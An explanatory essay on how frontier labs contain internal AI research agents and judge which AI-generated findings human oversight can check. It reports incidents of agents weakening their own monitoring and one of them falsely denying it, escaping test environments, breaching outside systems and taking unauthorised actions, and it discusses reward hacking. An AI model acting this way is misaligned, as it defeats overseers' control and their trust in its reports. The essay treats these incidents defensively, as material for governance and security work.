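# Containing frontier AI development, and when human oversight of AI-generated research can be relied on

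## What containment and oversight mean when AI does much of a lab's research

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. Until about 2023, people at these labs wrote the code and ran the experiments. Since then, the labs have handed a growing share of the work to research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research or engineering steps by themselves. Today's models now help build the models that will replace them. Recursive self-improvement would be a system designing and developing its own successor without people, and both companies say they have not reached this point.

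An AI agent doing research on a lab's computers can do damage there, so the lab has to limit what the agent can reach. This is usually called containment. The agent can also produce a flawed result that ends up in the next model, so somebody has to understand the work well enough to catch the flaw. This is usually called oversight, though people use both words loosely.

### From an idea to a released model

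*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A lab repeats this cycle many times at small scale before it commits to training and releasing a new model. Agents now take part in every step, to varying degrees.

The cycle starts with a question, such as whether a different mixture of training text would make a model better at mathematics. People still largely choose which questions to pursue. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the remaining human advantage is judgement about which problems are worth the effort, which results are sound and when to give up on a line of work. That advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour, gave various models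 the record up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best November 2025 model above the human's choice 51% of the time, and the suggestion from its best April 2026 model above it 64% of the time. The comparison favours the models because Anthropic picked only moments where the human choice had room for improvement.

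Designing an experiment mostly means writing and debugging code and collecting data, and agents write most of the code. Running it can be as simple as starting the code, or it can require spreading a job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days. On a recurring test in which a model must make a small training program run faster without breaking it, Claude's speedup rose from threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

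Agents also help analyse results by drawing charts and spotting patterns across runs, and in at least one case they have carried out the whole research cycle. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

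The model itself is then trained in two main stages (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). In pretraining, it learns the patterns in a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Agents can monitor a training run for problems, but in March 2026 Chan and colleagues found little data on how well they do this. Labs often use a new model for their own work before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's charts, for example, show separate dates for internal access to its Claude Mythos Preview model and its later release. A new model may therefore be doing research inside the lab before anyone outside can examine it.

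### How much of the work labs delegate

Three figures from 2026, all from Anthropic, give a sense of scale. They measure different things, so they can't be read as a single trend.

The most quoted figure is that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company suspects that this is also somewhat high.

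Output of code grows faster than output of research because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reading and reviewing. If writing code becomes eight times faster and nothing else changes, the same work takes 65% of a week (60% plus 5%), which makes the engineer about one and a half times as productive.

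Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, collaborates on more than 90%, and is fully autonomous in none of the work measured, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026). The terms come from a 0-to-5 scale that the research group Epoch AI set out in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). At level 3, "collaborates", the AI does large pieces under close direction while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. At level 5, the AI does the work from end to end with little or no human involvement.

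Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the move from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Under Epoch's narrower wording, a model can lead a task even when a person has chosen the task and, most likely, the direction too. The rating is also little guide to the quality of the supervision. Human approval is part of the definition of level 4, so a task counts as "led" by Claude whether the person approving it spends an afternoon on it or ten seconds.

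According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Epoch calls its own ratings on the scale quite subjective, and in Anthropic's study a Claude model was rating Claude's own part in the work. The increase in Claude's share is harder to doubt. IT之家 puts the share of work that Claude led at under 1% in February, and Reuters puts it at 1% in March. By either account, it rose to about a quarter within half a year.

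The remaining figure is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic puts it at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model again judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. Engineers also choose what to delegate, so the rate leaves out any tasks they kept for themselves because an agent seemed unlikely to manage them.

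Anthropic produced all of these numbers about itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The figures are enough to establish that delegation at Anthropic is large and growing fast, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast research is moving. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned in September 2026 against reading Anthropic's chart as a measure of research speed. In his view, delegating a task, automating it, automating the whole process around it and making faster progress are separate things, and software firms whose AI writes nearly all their code still need people and ship only moderately faster than before.

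### Three meanings of containment

The word "containment" has a longer history outside AI. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) notes that it once mainly meant the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion, and now comes up mostly in discussions of nuclear power. A reactor's containment building keeps something in, while the Cold War policy aimed to stop a rival from growing. Writers on AI use the word in both senses, often without saying which they mean.

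Containing an AI system, in the most literal sense, means isolating it. Engineers run an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and decide which files it can open, whether it can reach the internet, and which machines it can start jobs on.

A lab can also restrict how its own staff use a system. It might let only some teams run an unreleased model, or let agents write experiment code but forbid anyone from using them to change the software that monitors agents. These restrictions are separate from isolation, so two labs could isolate the same model equally well but allow it to do completely different work.

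In its widest sense, containment applies to the technology as a whole. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, did most to spread this idea. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he said it means that "we should always have the ability to slow down" or even stop completely. He is asking for that ability, rather than for development to be held back. The means go well beyond a pause. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* paraphrases his book *The Coming Wave* as describing interlocking technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms that keep a technology under society's control. The same summary admits that containment has a poor record, with examples from the printing press to Japan's resistance to foreign technology under the Tokugawa shoguns. In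 *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman concedes that containment looks impossible "on the face of it" but insists that it must be possible.

Suleyman also uses "containment" in more than one sense. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a constant need to "contain and align" a self-improving superintelligence, which sounds like limiting the system. It then gives that job to every lab, start-up and government, which sounds like society controlling the technology.

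Containment here means limits on what an AI system can reach or change and on what people may use it for. This narrower meaning is the useful one for someone running a lab. It excludes limits on the pace or scope of development, such as the coordinated slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026. A lab could have either kind of limit without the other. It could stop training new models while its existing agents move freely through its network, or it could confine every agent to a sandbox while those agents speed up its research tenfold.

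Isolation also does not protect a lab from using wrong research findings. The lab can stop an agent from sending files out, but it wants the agent's findings, which are useful only once someone takes them out of the sandbox and into the next training run. Someone therefore has to judge the work, because the sandbox gives no protection from a wrong finding once it is in use, whether it came from an honest error or from a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

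### Oversight and the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as the extent to which people understand the research process and exercise informed control over it so that it produces what they want, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. The definition requires both understanding and control, so it isn't met by an expert who sees that an experiment is flawed but cannot stop it, or by a manager who can stop it but doesn't know what it tests.

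A researcher can approve an AI agent's work without overseeing it, and an outsider may not see the difference. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether more mathematical text in the training data would improve a small model. The agent trains one model on the old mixture and one on the new, then returns clean code, a chart and a recommendation to switch, because the new model answers 61% of the test questions correctly and the old one 58%. The researcher reads the summary, finds it plausible and approves. But the agent had trained the second model for 20% longer, which could account for the entire gain. The researcher had the authority to approve the switch but could not have said what the comparison held constant. A colleague who asks what was held constant, opens the two configuration files and orders a rerun at equal length has overseen the work, even if the rerun confirms the result.

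Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that the research process needs and the oversight it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools that a lab could use. A lab may leave some of this capacity unused, skipping checks to save money or through negligence. They examine only what raises or lowers the need for oversight and don't say how much is enough, because more oversight takes money and research time, and people weigh those differently.

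As a crude simplification, suppose we measure oversight only in hours of review. A team makes 40 changes a week that each need half an hour of review, so it needs 20 hours. It has 30 hours available but spends only 15, leaving a gap of 5 hours that it could close with the time it already has. Agents then raise the number of changes to 320 a week, which need 160 hours of review. Even if the time saved on coding raises the available hours to 50 and the team spends them all on review, the gap is 110 hours. Oversight also includes understanding, which hours measure poorly, so Chan and colleagues propose a range of metrics.

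Automation could also make oversight easier. Agents could make fewer errors than people, so that each change needs less checking. Their logs, written reasoning and other traces make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a lab can watch them continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. AI tools can also take over some of the checking. Chan and colleagues compare the prospect to high-level programming languages, which let developers write far more complex software than they could in a machine's own instructions and still have it behave roughly as intended. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because compilers, the programs that translate such languages, rarely make mistakes, as the paper notes, and do not choose which experiments to run or decide what the results mean.

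On the other hand, agents may make more errors than people, or errors that people find harder to notice. Some of these come from reward hacking, where a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the job, and others from an adversary tampering with the training data. Results may also rest on mathematics that no one at the lab knows. The volume of work matters too. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. And if each new model brings a bigger jump in capability, each decision to build one carries higher stakes and deserves more scrutiny, just when a lab is most tempted to hurry.

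The loss of hands-on knowledge may be the hardest of these effects to reverse. People who stop writing code and running experiments can lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot mistakes. Anthropic quotes one employee as saying that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is only one remark, but the employee presumably still had full formal power to approve or reject the work.

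Much depends on how a lab uses the time researchers save when agents take over routine coding. It can spend those hours on review or on building the next model sooner, and Chan and colleagues point out that the second choice also raises the need for oversight. Narayanan thinks people can stay in control without checking every task, provided that the overall process gives them enough points to step in and that labs invest in human understanding. On this view, human involvement is worth keeping even though it slows research. In a post that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI similarly warns that fully autonomous self-improvement could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand."

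## Setting limits on AI systems used inside the lab

### Why internal use needs limits of its own

Labs usually add safeguards to a model before selling it. They block some requests with filters and monitor for misuse, and the model can act only where a customer has connected it. Inside the lab, the same model may work for weeks or months without some of these safeguards. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

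The model is also closer to the things a lab most needs to protect. When an engineer starts an agent from a work account, the agent often gets that account's permissions, so it can open the same files, change the same code and start jobs on the same machines. The company granted those permissions to someone it had interviewed, could dismiss and expected to work at human speed. An agent asked only to fix a chart needs almost none of them.

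A lab's internal AI systems may be well ahead of anything public in cybersecurity or biology, which gives foreign governments and other capable attackers good reason to steal, misuse or sabotage them. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report from the think tank IAPS, Acharya and Delaney say the industry's current security is probably too weak to stop such attackers. They also expect that future systems could do harm on their own, by running copies of themselves on company servers without permission, leaking their own code or corrupting the development of later models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an outside assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that these companies' internal agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments of this kind but could not make them highly robust. Acharya and Delaney want labs to learn from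 the strict security of nuclear and biological research. They also want the US government to evaluate internal systems more and provide intelligence to help defend them.

People inside the lab are also a danger. If a lab's best system is far ahead of public ones and nobody outside can see how the lab uses it, a few executives or engineers could use it to gain a great deal of power unnoticed. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, so the lab's restrictions on use have to apply to senior staff too.

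Some labs tie their internal rules to how capable a model is. In its answer for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI said that models that have reached, or that it expects to reach, the "Critical" level of its safety framework need extra safeguards during development, even if it never releases them. That is sensible for the strongest models, but every system needs some limits because even a much weaker model can delete a dataset or send a file to the wrong place.

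Labs also have to switch the limits on. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, complained that labs often run their internal models without key protections. "Internal safeguards have not been deployed," Chan told reporters in September 2026. He thought running with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he didn't name a specific one.

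The labs have confirmed part of this. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion that OpenAI models were later found to have carried out during an internal test. OpenAI described its safeguards during that test as "intentionally not enabled", and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic said that Claude models which hacked three companies during testing had run without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Labs have a reason to switch safeguards off in such tests, since a model that refuses to attack anything can't show how good it is at attacking. But the outer limits are then the only protection left, so they need to be stronger than usual. Both admissions concern tests, so they support Chan's complaint about testing but provide little evidence about the agents that do routine research.

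### Listing the systems and their permissions

A lab's first job is to list every AI system in internal use, because it can't limit a system it has forgotten about. For each system, the list should include the model and version, the team that runs it, the person responsible for it, the tools it can call and whose account it uses. The list should also cover experimental variants and agents that keep running after the person who started them has changed teams.

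Nobody can keep this list by hand when tens of thousands of agents run at once, as at Anthropic, and many exist only briefly. A companion report to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which gathers emerging practice from labs, governments and standards bodies, recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credential. The credential should expire, cover only stated actions and not be transferable to another agent. The agent can then act on an employee's behalf without using the employee's identity, so an investigator can later tell which of the two deleted a file. If the lab's machines refuse any agent without a credential, the list needs little manual upkeep. Researchers lose a little time whenever they set up a new kind of agent, and much more when the credential system fails, because no agent can start.

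For each system, the lab decides what it may read, change, spend and connect to. Here are three invented examples:

| System | May read | May change | May spend | May connect to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment agent | One project's code and data | Its own working folder | $2,000 of computing per job | Nothing outside the lab |
| Training-run watcher | The run's logs | Nothing | $20 a day | The service that alerts engineers |
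| Literature agent | Public papers | Its own notes | $50 a day | A fixed list of websites |

The experiment agent handles unreleased code but can't send it anywhere. The literature agent reads text written by outsiders, which may contain hidden instructions for AI systems, but it never sees the code. One agent with both sets of permissions would save a researcher some copying and pasting, but would also give a malicious web page a route to the lab's code.

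A cap on spending limits the damage even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. Suppose an agent mistakenly starts a job on 1,000 chips on a Friday evening, at $3 per chip per hour, and an engineer notices 60 hours later. The mistake costs $180,000. A cap of $2,000 would have stopped the job after 40 minutes. The cap will also occasionally stop a legitimate run that had nearly finished, and a researcher will have to start again.

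The general rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is that a system gets only the permissions its task needs. Companies tend to set a person's permissions once per role, but the Singapore report recommends that an agent's permissions change with the task. An agent would lose the right to edit code when it moves on to summarising results, and would need explicit approval for any new permission. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, one of the report's examples, has no network access by default and can edit files only in the folder where it is working. Anthropic argues that limits on files and the network are both necessary because neither is effective alone.

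Narrow permissions slow research because exploratory work is hard to specify in advance. Suppose a team runs 50 agent jobs a day and one in ten needs something outside its permissions. If someone answers each request within half an hour, the five blocked jobs lose at most two and a half hours in total. If the requests each wait ten hours overnight, the jobs lose 50 hours. Researchers with a deadline will then ask for broad permissions from the start, and the agents will end up with an employee's full access again. Narrow permissions are likely to last only where someone answers requests quickly or automatic rules approve the harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that protective measures can make systems less useful, and says developers typically layer several of them instead of relying on one.

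### Widening access in stages

Nobody knows at first how a new model will behave with real tools, so a lab can start it in a closed test environment, then let one team use it on copies of real data, and only later open it to other teams and to shared code. Before each stage, the lab should write down what would justify the next one, who has to approve it, and what would return the model to an earlier stage. Amazon's cloud division has published a scheme in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and can gain autonomy, which the system automatically reduces after a security event.

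A test by the UK AI Security Institute gives some idea of how long a stage should last. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs (8.2%), agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public software project. If 8.2% is the true rate and the runs are independent, a trial of 20 runs has an 18% chance of showing no unauthorized actions (0.918 to the power of 20), and a trial of 50 runs has a 1.4% chance.

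Rarer behaviour takes much longer to rule out. After *n* trial runs without a bad one, the lab can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Three hundred clean runs are therefore compatible with a rate of 1%. At that rate, if the lab then gave the same access to 30,000 agents, about 300 would behave badly. The calculation assumes that the trial resembles real work and that the model doesn't behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

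The output lost by waiting seems modest for one model. If full access would make a team 20% more productive, the team would lose about four working days of output over a four-week wait. But a lab that brings a new model into internal use every month would lose output at this rate continuously, and its staff would never have full use of the latest model. I expect the waiting period to be the step labs are most tempted to shorten.

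### Keeping records and preparing to stop

When a limit fails, the lab needs to find out what the agent did, so it should keep a record of the instructions the agent received, every tool call and its settings, the results and, where possible, the agent's written reasoning. The agent must not be able to alter this record. In one common design, a separate system stores each entry with a short fingerprint, which it calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. This reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, and it works only if a copy of the latest fingerprint is kept where the agent can't change it.

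Keeping records barely slows research, but Google points out in its guidance on agents that records can contain sensitive data and need protection. Reading the records takes more work than keeping them. After the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators used AI tools to go through the agents' records, and Chan called those tools "super, super unreliable".

Monitoring software needs the same separation from the agents. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring and that one of them had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since reinforced its protections and admits it doesn't fully understand the behaviour. The two incidents happened during internal coding work, and OpenAI did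 not count them among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A lab judges severity partly from its monitoring, which the agents had weakened, so that rating is less reliable, though it may well be right. The false denial is also a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

The lab also needs a stop switch that its agents can't disable. The Singapore report calls for switches that work on a single task, a session or the whole system, and for a way to reverse consequential actions. If an alert takes 10 minutes to appear and an engineer takes another 20 to act on it, an agent that takes one action every five seconds will take 360 actions before it is stopped. If one of them sent data outside the company, the switch came too late, and only denying the agent permission to send it would have helped.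 A false alarm can also interrupt weeks of training, so a lab that saves its progress often will find it easier to use the switch.

A lab should decide in advance who will investigate an incident, which systems will stay off in the meantime and whom to warn. OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after another escape from a test environment, its second pause in three months, which shows that a lab can accept a large loss of research time. Warnings to outsiders have been slower. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Laws on internal use are starting to require some reports, but a lab can set its own deadline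 for warning anyone affected without waiting for a law, and the deadline takes up no research time until something goes wrong.

These limits need to be tested in advance. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing safeguards individually to find weak ones, then together, because safeguards that work alone can fail in combination.

### The argument that containment is impossible

None of these steps is guaranteed to work, and a well-known argument holds that none ever could be. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues), a 2016 preprint published in a journal in 2021, first set out this argument. It starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

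Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker, a procedure that always finishes and correctly determines whether a given program will harm people. For any program T, we could build a larger program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The larger program does harm if and only if T stops, so we could find out whether T stops by applying the harm checker to the larger program. Doing this for every T would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved cannot be done. So there is no perfect harm checker.

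The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A lab can give up on allowing every harmless action. The theorem doesn't rule out crude rules that block all the harmful actions of some kind along with many useful ones, and least privilege consists of such rules. An agent without a network connection can't send out stolen code or download a helpful paper. The lab accepts the lost research so that it doesn't have to predict which connections would be harmful.

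The theorem also concerns a single procedure that works for every program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program or a restricted class of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this and give train scheduling as an example. They doubt that such proofs could help with a superintelligence, which would run arbitrary programs and take the state of the whole world as its input. I think they are right about a system with that much freedom, but a lab doesn't have to give that freedom to a research agent.

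Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result and consider what is still possible. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always stops. If the input is *L* bits long, one could in principle check all 2^*L* possible inputs. But for 100 bits, or about a dozen letters of text, a computer that made a billion checks a second would need 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter, in which a separate program, the judge, examines every output and replaces anything it rejects with a harmless default.

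Agents complicate this because they run a model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. A judge that checks each output separately also doesn't check their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps. That makes its properties decidable in principle, though they stress that it doesn't make the system aligned or the check quick. They regard writing the judge as the main practical difficulty.

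A lab can write software to enforce some limits on an AI agent. For example, it can require that the agent write only to its own folder, open no outside connections and stop after 500 steps. The software around the agent can enforce these limits without anyone needing to understand how the agent works, and engineers can test that software and prove parts of it correct. The limits are then as reliable as the software and the hardware it runs on. Nobody knows how to write a comparable check for whether an agent reports its results honestly.

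### Containing an agent and controlling it

After the incidents of summer 2026, labs moved quickly to tighten their limits. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that "we can't contain or control what we can't see", and that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

The British test supports the distinction in the title. The agents took their 19 unsanctioned actions inside the sandbox, which worked as its builders intended. Bhushan argues that the problem was that the agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise. This could still be called a failure of containment if the agents' job didn't require those permissions, since tighter ones would have stopped them. But an agent that maintains a lab's software has to be able to change it, and a list of permitted files can't separate good changes from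 bad ones. OpenAI could put its monitoring code out of its agents' reach, but it can't do that with all the code it wants them to improve.

Verma's point about seeing is too strong for containment. A computer without a network connection stays offline whether or not anyone is watching, and a spending cap stops a job that nobody has noticed. Limits like these are most valuable where detection is poor. Control does depend on seeing, because people can't correct an agent's course unless they notice the problem in time to act. They also have to look to know whether the limits held.

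Monitoring AI agents at scale takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a lab's agents complete 30,000 jobs a day and 30 of these go seriously wrong. A monitor catches 90% of the bad jobs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. That makes 27 real alarms and about 300 false ones a day, and three bad jobs still get through. At 20 minutes per alarm, investigating them all takes 109 hours a day, or about 14 full-time staff. Narrowing the agents' permissions reduces this work. If only 3,000 of the jobs can access anything important and the lab monitors only those, false alarms fall to about 30 a day, and a team of three can investigate every alarm.

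## Deciding which kinds of AI-generated research can be checked

Even a well-contained agent can produce a wrong finding, and how hard the mistake is to catch depends mostly on the kind of task.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) places research tasks on a range from crisp to fuzzy, an idea from the safety researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Writing the code for an experiment is mostly crisp, since the code either does what the design requires or it doesn't. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply for a lab's own models, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

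Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Nobody can write down a complete rule for what a bus looks like, but people can tell whether a photograph contains one. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement is systematically wrong, so approval is poor evidence that an answer is correct. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have approved a paper that assumed it existed. A modern lab has a similar problem judging whether a set of honesty tests shows that a more capable model will be honest.

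Adding reviewers helps with ordinary mistakes. If five reviewers each err 20% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. But if all five hold the same false belief, the vote is no better than one reviewer's opinion.

Most research tasks combine work that is easy to check with work that depends on judgement. In automated red teaming, agents try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and running the attempts is easy to check. But someone also has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a believable situation and decide whether a strange transcript shows misbehaviour. These small judgements affect larger ones, such as whether the whole experiment was valid. It is therefore more useful for a lab to classify each part of a task separately than to give the whole task one label.

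### Why safety research gets less feedback

Researchers trying to make a model more capable can usually measure whether they have succeeded. They train a model, test it on a benchmark, change the training and test again. A bad idea shows up as a disappointing score, often within days.

Safety researchers mostly want to know whether a model would do something harmful if it had a real opportunity. Giving a powerful model that opportunity isn't safe, so they use proxies such as simulated scenarios, signals inside the network and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well the proxy's results apply to the real case, and that judgement is fuzzy even when the proxy produces an exact number.

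Mistakes also take longer to discover. Physicists abandoned the aether because Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment failed to detect an effect it predicted, and Einstein offered a better theory in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to give models the aims their developers intend, can't rely on this kind of correction. If a lab wrongly concludes that a model is safe, it may not discover the mistake until after it has deployed the model.

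Capability research is usually easier to check than safety research, though a model can do well on a capability benchmark and still disappoint its users, and some safety failures are easy to score. Agents can most safely speed up the parts of AI development whose results are easy to check, and more of those parts are in capability research. A lab that automates whatever it can check will therefore tend to speed up capability research more than safety research.

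### Machine-checked proofs

AI-generated research can be checked best in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program can verify every step. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", with part of an idealised fluid becoming infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents took 88 hours and sent one another almost five million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. Nobody has to read the messages to trust the proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how the agents found it.

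People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. The Goldbach conjecture, for instance, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone's definition of "prime" accidentally admits every odd number, the formal statement becomes trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept a proof of that statement, even though it wouldn't prove the Goldbach conjecture.

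A milder version of this happened with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The five experts had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. They had spent the start of November comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. This work needed specialists, but took far fewer hours than checking the whole argument by hand.

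Checking a proof also doesn't show who deserves credit for it. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. The Navier–Stokes proof rests heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had used OpenAI's models on related problems, also appeared to suggest that the company's researchers or agents had benefited from that work. OpenAI denied all allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Inside a lab, a proof can likewise pass the checker without revealing whether an agent discovered the method or copied it from a colleague's folder, which matters to anyone using the result to measure the agent's ability.

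A proof can be valid without being understandable. The Lean community has full confidence in the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) points out that explaining the argument is a separate job. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof in his own project "the most horrendous I have ever read". A lab can safely use a theorem whose proof it doesn't understand, but may struggle to extend it.

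"Checked in Lean" can also mean less than it appears to. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45% of them with some Lean code, and later retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, warns that AI-generated Lean code needs tests before anyone relies on it and that many of these papers had not yet had them. For example, Lean lets an author assume a statement without proving it, so a reviewer should list every assumption. Lean has also had a bug that affected its soundness. According to the post, Lean checks are still meaningful despite these problems, and the successful reviews of 2026 support that view.

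### Fixed tests and answer keys

Code is nearly as easy to check when someone has fixed the tests in advance. In the recurring test where Claude made a small training program 52 times faster, the new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so a lab can't expect its real training runs to become 52 times faster. It is more informative to compare Claude's speedup with those achieved by earlier models and a skilled person on the same code.

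The checks cover only what their authors thought to measure. For example, an agent might speed up a routine by rounding numbers more coarsely. The results could match the old code's for 1,000 training steps but diverge over a million. Before adopting the routine, the lab should run it for longer and on a larger model. This takes computing time but little human judgement.

Another weakness of problems with known answers is that the people who write the answers can get them wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The graders had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but these turned out to be right after the experts rechecked their own solutions and corrected subtle errors.

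This is encouraging about the model, but it also shows that answer keys can be wrong. The experts rechecked their work because the model disagreed with it. If a model and an expert make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to look. Some of the experts had used AI tools for their solutions, which makes a shared mistake a little more likely. A correct number can also come from a bad argument, and *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, notes that numerical agreement alone doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid. This may not matter if the lab needs only the number, but someone has to check the reasoning if the lab wants to apply it elsewhere.

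### Research with a score

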